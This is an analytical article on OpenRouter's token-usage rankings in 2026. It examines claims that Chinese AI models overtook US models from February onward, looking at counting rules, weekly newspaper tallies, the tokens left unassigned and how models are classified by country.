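# Chinese AI models overtake US models in OpenRouter token usage, February–March 2026

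## What OpenRouter is and what its rankings count

In the week of 9–15 February 2026, Chinese AI models processed more tokens than US models on OpenRouter for the first time, 4.12 trillion to 2.94 trillion, according to tallies from OpenRouter's public rankings. On 28 February, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported this as a Chinese lead in "global token usage".

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many AI models through one connection and pay for them with one bill. Its rankings are based on the traffic it handles, so the conclusions that the February figures can support depend on what OpenRouter counts and leaves out.

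### Tokens, weights and the API

A large language model takes in text and continues it, processing the text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. For English, OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of four characters to a token, or 75 words to 100 tokens. By that rule, the Chinese total for that week would be about three trillion words. The exact count varies because models use different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens.

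The prompt is the text sent to a model, and the completion is the text it returns. A prompt usually holds much more than a question, because software also sends standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or program code the model needs. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that by late 2025 the average request had more than 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 completion tokens. Prompts therefore made up more than nine tenths of the token volume. The completion count also includes reasoning tokens, the intermediate working that some models write before they answer.

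Most people use a model through a chat website or an app, but developers use an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The developer's program sends the API a prompt and the name of a model, and receives a completion. The developer is charged for the tokens in both, usually at a higher price for those in the completion.

Who can offer such an API depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. A developer that keeps them private, as Anthropic does with its Claude models, controls every channel through which customers can reach the model. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and any company with suitable hardware can host it and set its own price. Stripe's *Tokens and pricing*, a guide for software businesses, distinguishes a model's author, the organization that created it, from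 its provider, the service that runs it and sets the rate. OpenRouter ranks by author, so another company may have processed the tokens listed under DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on servers in another country.

### The path of a request

OpenRouter explains in its documentation how its service works. A developer opens an account and deposits US dollars to buy credits. The developer's program then sends OpenRouter a request with a prompt and the name of a model. OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider that hosts the model and, if that provider returns an error, tries the next one. The provider runs the model and returns the completion and the number of tokens it processed. OpenRouter calculates the cost from that number, deducts it from the developer's credits and passes the completion back.

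OpenRouter logs the time, model and token counts of each request. It keeps the text itself only if the customer agrees, in return for a 1% discount. The rankings therefore draw on the same kind of record OpenRouter uses for billing, which is a good reason to trust the counts, however one interprets them.

OpenRouter adds no markup to the providers' prices and charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credits. Its interface follows the format of OpenAI's API, so programs written for OpenAI's models need little change. Switching models can require only editing the model's name in the request, so traffic can move quickly when a new model comes out or a price changes.

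OpenRouter started in early 2023. In August 2026 it had 90 employees and was handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies, according to OpenRouter (2026). It was much smaller in February. Announcing a funding round in May, OpenRouter (2026) said its weekly volume had grown from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in the previous six months. The venture capital firm a16z, one of its investors, had given a somewhat higher starting figure of more than 1 trillion tokens a day in December 2025. On either figure, the February week fell in the middle of a period of rapid growth, when a model developer's volume could rise while its share fell.

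OpenRouter was still an independent start-up at the time. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy it in August 2026 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at $7.5 billion or more (Dina, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*). Stripe (2026) announced in November that the purchase was complete.

### The counting rules

According to a late October 2026 version of its rankings page, OpenRouter counts prompt and completion tokens together and totals them by UTC day, after excluding any request that a user or an app keeps private. The "This Week" leaderboard covers the latest seven complete days. OpenRouter's downloadable dataset instead uses ISO calendar weeks, which start on Monday, according to its documentation. The week of 9–15 February 2026 was one such week, so a leaderboard from a few days later covers different days and will not match that week's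 figures.

OpenRouter totals each variant of a model separately, which affects the rankings. A variant can be a free version alongside the paid one, or a version with lower prices for work sent in batches. In late October, the free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a Chinese model, ranked fourth for the week with 12.6 trillion tokens, and the paid variant had another 1.47 trillion. Together they would have passed the third-placed model, which had 13.8 trillion.

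The Top Models chart at the top of the page names the nine most-used models of each period and groups the rest as Others. The nine can change every week, so a model can drop into Others even though its use has hardly changed. Adding up Chinese and US tokens from the named models alone leaves out everything in Others. The dataset is more detailed. It lists the top 50 models for each day, with one row for the remainder, and goes back to 1 January 2025.

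Another chart on the page, Market Share, ranks developers by requests. A company's standing can differ greatly between the two measures because a few long requests can use more tokens than many short ones. MiniMax and the French developer Mistral AI each had 2.0% of requests in the week beginning 19 October, though MiniMax had a model in fourth place by tokens and Mistral had none in the top ten.

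None of the charts measures users or spending, as OpenRouter states. It also urges caution in comparing token counts between models, because some models write more than others and each provider counts tokens with its own tokenizer. If one tokenizer splits a page into 500 tokens and another splits it into 600, the second model shows 20% more volume for reading the same page. OpenRouter publishes no correction for this, so a narrow lead in tokens could in principle come from the tokenizers alone.

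The mid-September 2026 version of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* also stated that its figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, not the whole market or what customers buy directly from a model's developer. CGTN's word "global" goes beyond that scope.

### Which rules applied in February

These written rules date from months after the event. Archived copies of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* from about 7 and about 25 February 2026 contain headings and ranked lists but no explanation of the method. Other evidence fills this gap for some of the rules.

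| Rule in October 2026 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prompt and completion tokens added together | Almost certainly the same. Aubakirova and colleagues used this sum for 2025, and the dataset, which uses it from January 2025 onwards, matches the public chart. |
| Daily totals in UTC | Very probably the same. The 2025 study and the dataset both use UTC. |
| Variants ranked separately | The same, at least for free variants. Trinity Large Preview (free), a US model, was ninth in late February with 485 billion tokens. |
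| Private requests excluded | Unknown. |
| Nine models named, the rest in Others | Uncertain. The September rules put the cut-off at ten. |
| Market Share counts requests | Different. In February the chart showed each developer's share of tokens. |

The change in Market Share is the most likely to mislead readers, because a developer's percentages from February and October are shares of different things. Comparing them would show a trend that never happened. OpenRouter doesn't say how much traffic its rule on private requests excludes, so if the rule applied in February, nobody outside the company can tell whether the excluded traffic went more to Chinese models or US ones.

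### The baseline from 2025

The main source on earlier OpenRouter traffic, against which February can be compared, is a study by Aubakirova and colleagues covering more than 100 trillion tokens. They used metadata from each request (the time, model, provider, token counts and some technical details) and had no access to the text of prompts or completions. The records cover billions of requests over about two years, but most comparisons between models use weekly totals from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025.

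The study sorts models by whether their weights are public and where their developers are based. Its "Chinese" group includes organizations in China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024. Their share then grew, mostly in the second half of 2025, and came close to 30% in some weeks. It averaged about 13.0% over the year, compared with 13.7% for open-weight models from the rest of the world and about 70% for closed models from outside China.

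These three averages add up to a little under 97%. The study does not give a separate share for closed Chinese models, which would have to fit into the remaining 3% or so, so the 13.0% slightly undercounts Chinese models as a whole. The 13.0% is also a share of all the tokens in the data, including those of rarely used models, so it is not directly comparable with a percentage calculated from the named models on the chart.

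DeepSeek supplied most of the Chinese volume, with its open-weight models processing 14.37 trillion tokens over the period. The other four Chinese developers in the study's top ten for open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, processed 8.95 trillion between them. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-weight tokens at the end of 2024, but by late 2025 no single model had more than a quarter. Use tended to jump when a strong new model came out, and the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues took this as a sign of real production use rather than curiosity. That inference is reasonable, but metadata cannot confirm it, because a long experiment and a working product leave similar records.

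The people who wrote the study had a stake in the company it describes. Alex Atallah is OpenRouter's chief executive, and Chris Clark and Justin Summerville also work there. Malika Aubakirova and Anjney Midha were at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) when they wrote it. *OpenRouter more than doubles valuation to $1.3B in a year* (Bort, 2026) reported that the venture firms a16z and Menlo Ventures led a $40 million investment in OpenRouter in June 2025, about half a year before the study appeared.

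The study's interpretations need more caution than its counts. Both organizations gain if readers believe that developers need many models and switch between them often, because that is the case for using a router. They also gain if readers take OpenRouter for a good sample of AI use in general, and the study calls the platform "a representative lens" on how people use these models. It is hard to see how either organization would gain from overstating the Chinese share in particular.

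The conclusion by Aubakirova and colleagues that the share of open-weight models, Chinese and other, had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30% was soon out of date. According to Minevich's commentary *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026), Chinese models alone accounted for more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic by August 2026. However, the commentary's total of more than 20 trillion tokens a week is hard to reconcile with the 10 trillion a day that OpenRouter reported in the same month. Aubakirova and colleagues' data end on 30 November 2025, ten weeks before the week in which the Chinese total first exceeded the US total.

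## The weekly figures and how long the lead lasted

Chinese models led on OpenRouter for two weeks in February 2026 and lost the lead in the last week of the month. They led again for five weeks, from 2 March to 5 April, but lost the lead again before the end of April. Since 27 April they have led every week, including the latest, 30 November to 6 December, when the Chinese total was 131.44 trillion tokens and the US total was 21.26 trillion.

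### Who adds up the figures

OpenRouter's chart shows token usage by model. The national totals come from National Business Daily (NBD), a Chinese financial newspaper. Its reporters sort the named models by country and add up their tokens, usually on the Monday after the week ends. They also give OpenRouter's total for the whole platform, which includes the "Others" category.

*全球AI大模型周调用量回落6.75%，TOP 5中国占四席* (Wen, 2026) gives figures for nine models in the latest week. Of the six Chinese models, two from DeepSeek had 85.9 and 13.3 trillion tokens, and one each from Z.ai, Tencent, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had 12, 10.7, 4.78 and 4.76 trillion, for a total of 131.44 trillion. The three US models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, had 9.21, 7.42 and 4.63 trillion, for a total of 21.26 trillion.

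Many other outlets repeated NBD's results, including CGTN in February and the state-run Global Times in October, in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). The number of news reports therefore adds little to the evidence, since most of them rely on totals calculated by one newspaper. Yicai, a Chinese business news organization, is an exception, and has recently published totals for the top ten models instead of nine.

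NBD probably first published its February tally between 23 and 28 February. The totals of 5.16 trillion and 2.7 trillion cover the week that ended on 22 February, and CGTN credited them to NBD on 28 February. NBD's website also has a report on the first overtaking, but it is dated 1 March, too late to be CGTN's source. The story was already circulating in English by 25 February, the date of an article from the technology site Dataconomy that Yang (2026) cites in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*. Its headline gave Chinese models a 61% market share on OpenRouter and did not use NBD's totals.

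### Week by week from February to May

According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, none of the nine named models in the week of 1 December 2025 was Chinese, and the whole platform processed 6.18 trillion tokens. A tally of this kind would therefore have put the Chinese total at zero ten weeks before the overtaking. Developers were already using Chinese models, as Aubakirova and colleagues found, but none ranked high enough to be named. By 2–8 February the Chinese total was 2.27 trillion tokens, and two weeks later it was 127% higher.

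NBD usually gives each weekly total with its percentage change, so the previous week's total can be calculated. For 9–15 March, Song (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜*, reported a Chinese total of 4.69 trillion tokens, up 11.83%, and a US total of 3.294 trillion, down 9.33%. The previous week's totals must therefore have been about 4.19 trillion for Chinese models and 3.63 trillion for US models. In its 9 March headline, NBD gave the same Chinese total of 4.19 trillion, up 34.9%, which implies about 3.11 trillion for the last week of February. NBD also wrote in that headline that Chinese models had passed US ones "again", and Song counted 9–15 March as only the second straight week of the lead, so US models must have been ahead in the last week of February.

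Two sources give different US totals for 16–22 March. *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026), a blog post by AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide, reports 2.954 trillion tokens, down 10.32%, while Science and Technology Daily's *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (2026) reports 3.536 trillion, up 7.35%. Both percentages are calculated from Song's 3.294 trillion, so the sources disagree only about that week. The gap of 0.58 trillion is about the usage of one model near the bottom of the list, so one count may include a model that the other omits. Both sources give the Chinese total as 7.359 trillion.

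Song (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, reports that usage across the whole platform was growing quickly and reached 46.7 trillion tokens in the week of 22–28 June. Growth had paused in April. NBD's headline of 20 April described ten weeks of increases followed by two of decline, so the increases ran to 5 April, and every weekly total before 9–15 March was below that week's 16.9 trillion.

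*中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席* (Song, 2026) reports that the week of 1–7 June was the sixth in a row in which Chinese models led. The run therefore began in the week of 27 April to 3 May, which means Chinese models did not lead the week before.

All figures in the table are in trillions of tokens. Those marked ≈ are calculated from a percentage change. "Under" and "over" mark limits that follow from neighbouring weeks or from which country led. A dash means there is no figure.

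| Week in 2026 | Platform total | Chinese total | US total | Ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 February | under 16.9 | 2.27 | over 2.27 | US | NBD |
| 9–15 February | under 16.9 | 4.12 | 2.94 | Chinese | NBD |
| 16–22 February | under 16.9 | 5.16 | 2.7 | Chinese | NBD, through CGTN |
| 23 February–1 March | under 16.9 | ≈3.11 | over 3.11 | US | Song, 16 March |
| 2–8 March | under 16.9 | 4.19 | ≈3.63 | Chinese | Song, 16 March |
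| 9–15 March | ≈16.9 | 4.69 | 3.294 | Chinese | Song, 16 March; AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide |
| 16–22 March | 20.4 | 7.359 | 2.954 or 3.536 | Chinese | AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide; Science and Technology Daily |
| 23–29 March | 20.4 to 27 | ≈9.86 | – | Chinese | Yang |
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 12.96 | 3.03 | Chinese | Yang |
| 6–12 April | under 27 | – | – | uncertain | Song, 29 June |
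| 13–19 April | under 27 | – | – | uncertain | Song, 29 June |
| 20–26 April | under 31.8 | – | over the Chinese total | US | Song, 8 June |
| 27 April–3 May | under 31.8 | over the US total | – | Chinese | Song, 8 June |
| 4–10 May | under 31.8 | over the US total | – | Chinese | Song, 8 June |

### The break at the end of February

In the week of 23 February to 1 March, the Chinese total fell by about 40%, from 5.16 trillion tokens to 3.11 trillion, although overall traffic on OpenRouter was still rising. A Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, remained the most used that week and held first place in all five weeks from 9 February to 15 March. But NBD's headline of 2 March reported that M2.5's volume had dropped by 37% in a week and that Z.ai's GLM-5 had fallen off the list.

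CGTN's ranking from a few days earlier put MiniMax M2.5 at about 1.7 trillion tokens and GLM-5 at more than 600 billion. If MiniMax M2.5 finished the week near that level, its 37% drop amounted to about 1 trillion tokens. By this rough estimate, that drop and GLM-5's 600 billion together account for roughly three quarters of the fall in the Chinese total.

Only MiniMax M2.5's decline certainly reflects lower use. GLM-5 moved into the "Others" category, which removed its tokens from the Chinese total, but its actual use may have fallen by far less than the amount removed.

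US models must have gained at least 15% on the previous week's 2.7 trillion tokens to be ahead. CGTN published its report of a Chinese lead on the Saturday of the week in which Chinese models lost that lead.

Chinese models regained the lead in the week of 2–8 March by about 0.56 trillion tokens. Hunter Alpha, a stealth model, ranked seventh the following week with 0.666 trillion, so classifying a single model of that size differently could have changed the result. By 16–22 March the lead was at least 3.8 trillion, too large for reclassifying one such model to reverse it.

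### The break in April

The second break came soon after the largest Chinese lead of the spring. In the week of 30 March to 5 April, the Chinese total was more than four times the US total, and Chinese models took the top six places. Nearly half of the Chinese volume came from two versions of one new model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. According to *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), the free variant processed 4.6 trillion tokens and the preview version 1.64 trillion. On Saturday 4 April, Qwen3.6 Plus processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a single-day record for the platform.

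Accounts of this week also differ slightly. People's Daily's *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (2026) gives a Chinese total of 12.27 trillion tokens and ends the week on 4 April, a day earlier than Yang does. A missing day should change the total by nearly 2 trillion, but the gap is only 0.69 trillion. People's Daily may have added up only the top six models and left out a Chinese model further down.

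Use of the platform then fell for two weeks, and NBD linked the reversal to the rising price of computing power in a headline on 20 April. US models moved ahead at some point in the three weeks after 5 April. They led in the week of 20–26 April, when the platform total was already growing again. Either side may have led in each of the two weeks before that, so the break in the Chinese lead lasted between one and three weeks.

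The loss of Qwen3.6 Plus alone could not have caused the break. Without its two versions, the Chinese total in the peak week would still have been 6.72 trillion tokens, more than twice the US total of 3.03 trillion. Other Chinese models must also have lost tokens or dropped off the list, unless US models more than doubled their volume within three weeks.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was probably among the leading models during the break. Song reported that it dropped out of the top five in the week of 1–7 June for the first time in nearly two months, which puts its return in about the second week of April. That doesn't establish which model was first on 20–26 April. By 11–17 May the top model was Tencent's Hy3 preview, whose use had grown by 210% in a week, according to an 18 May NBD headline.

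### The lead since 27 April

The Chinese lead then widened greatly, though not steadily. Chinese models processed 4.4 times as many tokens as US models in early June and 14.1 times as many in the week of 20–26 July. *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026), Eastmoney's reprint of an NBD report, explains that only one US model was on the list that week and that the US total had fallen by 68% in seven days. Song's *前五全是中国产品！中国AI大模型调用量连续十四周领跑* (2026) reports that the US total rose by 87% the following week, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna joined the list.

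In September the gap was much smaller. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna in first place for 7–13 September, with 18.2 trillion tokens. Chinese models still had the higher total because seven of the top ten were Chinese. During the break in the Chinese lead in February, a Chinese model ranked first but US models had the higher total.

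In November, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported a 30th straight week of the Chinese lead, and *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍* (Song, 2026) reported a 31st, with the highest Chinese total so far. The table shows token usage for selected weeks, in trillions.

| Week in 2026 | Platform total | Chinese total | US total | Chinese total as a multiple of US | Week of the run | Source |
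|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 June | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6 | Song, 8 June |
| 22–28 June | 46.7 | 20.39 | 4.25 | 4.8 | 9 | Song, 29 June |
| 20–26 July | 58 | 33 | 2.34 | 14.1 | 13 | Eastmoney |
| 27 July–2 August | 56.8 | 28.13 | 4.38 | 6.4 | 14 | Song, 3 August |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 | 20 | Yicai Global |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 4.6 | 24 | Chu |
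| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 5.8 | 30 | Yicai Global |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.94 | 13.94 | 11.9 | 31 | Song, 30 November |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 131.44 | 21.26 | 6.2 | 32 | Wen |

The multiples depend partly on how many models are counted. For 23–29 November, NBD added up nine models and Liu, writing for Yicai, added up ten. Their Chinese totals agreed, but Liu's US total was 4.33 trillion higher, at 18.27 trillion, which reduced the Chinese multiple from 11.9 to 9.1. The difference matches the volume of Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had slipped to tenth place. A week later, Nemotron was back among the nine, and NBD reported that the US total had grown by 52.5%. For the same week, Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*, reported growth of 16.4%. Chinese models led by a wide margin on either count, but the weekly changes in the size of their lead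 are much less meaningful than the headlines made them seem.

US developers still received slightly more requests than Chinese developers in the latest week. Liu put the four largest US developers at 46.9% of text requests and the four largest Chinese developers at 43.9%.

Much of the Chinese token total now comes from one model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017. It processed 100 trillion tokens in the last week of November and 85.9 trillion the following week, when it accounted for about 65% of the Chinese total. The other five Chinese models on NBD's list processed a combined 45.54 trillion that week, still more than twice the US total.

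## What the Chinese and US totals include and leave out

National Business Daily's totals cover only the nine most-used models on OpenRouter. In February and March 2026, models outside those nine processed more than 40% of all tokens, so US models may have been ahead overall in the first week of the reported Chinese lead. By October, the Chinese models among the nine processed more than half of all tokens, so US models could not have been ahead.

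### Checking the newspaper's totals

Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage for Third Straight*, confirms the method for 16–22 March. The Chinese total of 7.359 trillion tokens covers only five models, and the US total of 3.536 trillion covers only four, two from Anthropic and two from Google.

OpenRouter's archived leaderboard of 1 April gives an independent check on the newspaper totals. Among its top nine models, the Chinese ones total 10.10 trillion tokens and the US ones 3.03 trillion. The percentage changes in GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026) imply newspaper totals of 9.86 trillion and 3.01 trillion for 23–29 March, a week that mostly overlaps with the period the leaderboard covers.

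CGTN's February totals of 5.16 trillion and 2.7 trillion tokens add up to 7.86 trillion, but CGTN also reported 13.95 trillion for mid-February and described this as the volume of the top ten models. That description must be wrong, because the ten models on OpenRouter's 22 February list add up to only 9.16 trillion, and those on its 25 February list to 8.23 trillion. The 13.95 trillion is almost certainly the total for the whole platform.

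The 13.95 trillion total most likely belongs to 16–22 February, the same week as the 5.16 trillion figure. Platform volume rose every week from late January to early April. A forum user, humanspiral, put it at about 10 trillion tokens for the week of 2 February. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) gave a weekly total of about 12.1 trillion, and National Business Daily's figure for 9–15 March was 16.9 trillion. These numbers fit a steady rise if 12.1 trillion was the total for 9–15 February and 13.95 trillion was the total for the following week. Neither source dates its figure precisely enough to confirm this.

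The US total for 16–22 February also seems to leave out Trinity Large Preview, a model from the US company Arcee AI. On the list of 22 February, the five US models in the top nine add up to 3.10 trillion tokens with Trinity and 2.66 trillion without it. On the list of 25 February, the sums are 3.25 trillion and 2.76 trillion. The published total of 2.7 trillion falls between the two sums without Trinity. Including Trinity would have raised the US total to about 3.15 trillion, still well below the Chinese total.

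### Could the remaining tokens reverse the order?

The newspaper assigned 7.86 trillion of the 13.95 trillion tokens to China or the US, and the other 6.09 trillion to neither. Chinese models led by 2.46 trillion among the nine models, so US models were ahead overall only if they led by more than that within the remaining 6.09 trillion.

If all of those tokens went to Chinese or US models, the US share of them had to exceed 70%. In general, the share needed is

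1/2 + (C − U) / 2R

where C is the Chinese total, U is the US total and R is the number of remaining tokens. Models from other countries lower the threshold. If they had a tenth of the remaining tokens, for example, US models needed about 65%. Adding Trinity to the US total also lowers it slightly, from 70% to 68%.

The table applies the formula to five weeks, with volumes in trillions of tokens. The platform total for 9–15 February is the estimate from Gülen's figure.

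| Week in 2026 | Platform total | Chinese total | US total | Remaining tokens | Share of the remaining tokens that US models needed to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | ≈12.1 | 4.12 | 2.94 | ≈5.04 | 62% |
| 16–22 February | 13.95 | 5.16 | 2.7 | 6.09 | 70% |
| 16–22 March | 20.4 | 7.359 | 3.536 | 9.51 | 70% |
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 11.01 | 95% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 66.29 | Impossible |

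The result for 9–15 February, the week Chinese models were first reported to have overtaken US models, is the easiest to reverse. If the 13.95 trillion tokens belong to that week after all, the threshold falls to 59%.

For 5–11 October, Chu's figures leave 66.29 trillion tokens unassigned. Even if all of them belonged to US models, the US total would be 85.26 trillion, 1.48 trillion less than the Chinese total. It is certain which country leads whenever its models among the nine have more than half of the platform's tokens. Among the weeks with known totals, Chinese models first passed half on 20–26 July, with 33 trillion of 58 trillion tokens.

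The same doubt applies to a week in which US models led. For 13–19 April, Coinlive reported 4.908 trillion tokens for US models and 4.441 trillion for Chinese ones, out of 20.6 trillion. Chinese models needed only 52% of the remaining 11.25 trillion to be ahead. (Coinlive's percentage changes also imply that Chinese models led the week before, by 5.83 trillion to 4.07 trillion, so the April break in their lead lasted two weeks.)

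### Who processed the remaining tokens

OpenRouter's Market Share chart could have shown whether Chinese or US models led in the February weeks. At the time, it counted tokens by developer, including those from models used too little to appear among the nine. Archived copies of the page preserve the chart's figures for about late November 2025 and early January 2026, but only its heading for February.

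According to OpenRouter, four Chinese developers, Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, together had 16.7% of tokens in November. At about the same time, the newspaper's method, which counts only nine models, would have given a Chinese total of zero. The method favours whichever country's usage is concentrated in a few very popular models. In late 2025 that was the United States. By mid-February it was China, with MiniMax M2.5 alone supplying about half of the Chinese total.

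The January figures allow a rough estimate of the remaining tokens. OpenRouter's chart covered about one day, in which Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had 59.4% of tokens and DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Qwen had 22.8%. OpenAI had 8.9% without a single model in the top ten. Subtracting a daily average for the nine most-used models leaves about 500 billion tokens for that day:

- The four US developers had about 49% of them.
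- The four Chinese developers had about 20%.
- The French developer Mistral AI had about 9%.
- Smaller developers, which the chart does not name, had about 22%.

Excluding the smaller developers, US models led by 29 percentage points within the remaining tokens. The same margin would have given them a net gain of about 1.5 trillion tokens in the week of 9–15 February, enough to overcome their deficit of 1.18 trillion. In the week of 16–22 February, the gain would have been about 1.8 trillion, less than their deficit of 2.46 trillion.

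This estimate is uncertain because it combines one day's figures with a weekly list and depends on which countries the smaller developers came from. These developers probably included MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which had popular models but no entry of their own on the chart. If all the smaller developers were Chinese, the US margin would shrink to 7 points and Chinese models would keep the lead in both weeks. If all were American, the margin would grow to 51 points and US models would lead in both weeks.

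The remaining tokens may also have shifted towards US models in February. OpenRouter's list of 7 February had seven US models in its top ten. By 22 February, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had dropped out. These three had processed 1.05 trillion tokens between them on the earlier list. Some of their users must have moved to newer models, but any tokens the three models still processed no longer counted towards either country's total. Only one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.1, dropped out. On balance, either country's models could have led in the first week, and a Chinese lead in the second is more likely than not.

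Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) gives a fuller count for the spring, based on OpenRouter's weekly figures by developer. It found that Chinese developers had 52% of tokens over the four weeks to mid-April, while the US developers in its table had about 37%. The US share included 9.8% for OpenAI, which still had no model in the top ten. Chinese developers would have been ahead over the four weeks even if the remaining 11% had all gone to US developers.

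Codesota's count also gives a much smaller lead. Chinese developers processed about 1.4 times as many tokens as US ones over those four weeks, while the newspaper's totals for the three full weeks from 23 March to 12 April give a ratio of 2.8. The newspaper's method correctly put China ahead for that period but roughly doubled the ratio.

Other sources give lower Chinese shares that are hard to reconcile with these counts. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an estimate from the investment research firm Sacra, Asplund (2026) describes Chinese models as a small fraction of usage in March and more than half by August. Asplund also reports that Chinese volume grew sevenfold between those months while total volume nearly tripled, which implies a March share of about a fifth. But the five Chinese models in Lv's count alone had 36% of the platform's tokens on 16–22 March.

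Chu cites the US broadcaster CNBC as reporting that Chinese models had 6–13% of "uses" in February, but doesn't explain what counts as a use. The figure cannot be a share of all tokens in mid-February, because the Chinese models among the nine had about 37% in the week of 16–22 February. It may refer to requests, a particular group of customers or an earlier period.

National Business Daily's method of sorting nine models by developer suits a quick report, but anyone with access to the public dataset described in OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* could produce a much better count for February. Sorting all 50 models would leave far fewer tokens unassigned.

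### How 61% of ten models became 61% of all tokens

A separate claim circulated in late February that Chinese models had 61% of the OpenRouter market. The calculation was correct for the top ten models, among which Chinese models had processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens.

Gülen's article turned this into 61% of "total token consumption" on the platform. It also put the platform's weekly volume at about 12.1 trillion tokens. The 5.3 trillion tokens are 44% of that volume and 38% of 13.95 trillion.

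Ullah, writing for the website Aigazine, credited the figures to a post by Rohan Paul and correctly described 8.7 trillion tokens as the volume of the top ten. Ullah then made the same change by calling the Chinese portion 61% of total usage, and concluded that most activity on OpenRouter went through Chinese models.

Chinese models could have had a majority of all tokens on the platform, although the 61% figure is not evidence that they did. Their 44% share is a minimum because it leaves out Chinese models below the top ten. To reach half of a platform total of 12.1 trillion, Chinese models needed about 22% of the tokens outside the top ten. With a total of 13.95 trillion, they needed about 32%. Both percentages fall within the January estimate, which puts the Chinese share of tokens outside the top nine between 20% and 42%.

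### What makes a model Chinese

All of these totals depend on assigning each model to a country. National Business Daily uses the developer's country, so tokens count as Chinese even when a US company runs a Chinese open-weight model for a US customer.

Gülen quoted OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, describing Chinese open-weight models as "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". US companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February, according to Quartz (2026). The Chinese total therefore measures demand for models that Chinese companies trained, not how much Chinese customers used AI or how many tokens Chinese data centres processed.

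Products that one company builds from another's weights are harder to classify. In March, users noticed that Composer 2, a coding model from the US company Cursor, closely resembled Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Lv reported that Cursor soon acknowledged starting from the Chinese model, and that its founder said failing to mention this at launch was a mistake. Composer 2 counts as a US model when models are sorted by developer, although Moonshot AI did the initial training. Sorting by the origin of the weights would make it Chinese and leave out the work Cursor added.

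Codesota's list of Chinese labs includes TNG Tech, a German company that has published models made from DeepSeek's weights. A tally based on the developer's location would count those models as German. TNG was too small to affect Codesota's result, but how a popular model is classified could move trillions of tokens between the totals.

Sorting models by developer is practical because OpenRouter names a developer for nearly every model, while companies don't always disclose whose weights they started from. But it understates how much US products rely on Chinese training. Tokens processed by a derivative model count toward the total of the company that adapted it, and tokens processed by Cursor's own service would not appear on OpenRouter at all.

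### Models whose developer is unknown

A stealth model is one that a developer offers under a code name to test it. The developer may not reveal the model's identity until weeks later. Until then its country of origin is unknown, so a weekly tally published the following Monday must either leave the model out of both totals or rely on a guess.

In the developer figures from about late November 2025, "openrouter" appears as an author with 5.5% of tokens, most likely because the company listed stealth models under its own name. Anyone who sorted that list by the author's location would have counted those tokens as American. By October 2026, OpenRouter labeled such models "stealth".

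Pony Alpha was available in early February, and humanspiral identified it as a preview of GLM-5, which would make it a Chinese model from Z.ai. It was not in the top ten on 7 or 22 February. If it entered the top nine in between, leaving it out would have understated the Chinese total for the week Chinese models first overtook US models. Otherwise, its tokens were among those counted for neither country.

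Even if the Chinese total for the week of 9–15 March included Hunter Alpha's 0.666 trillion tokens, moving them to the US total would have left Chinese models ahead, by 4.02 trillion tokens to 3.96 trillion.

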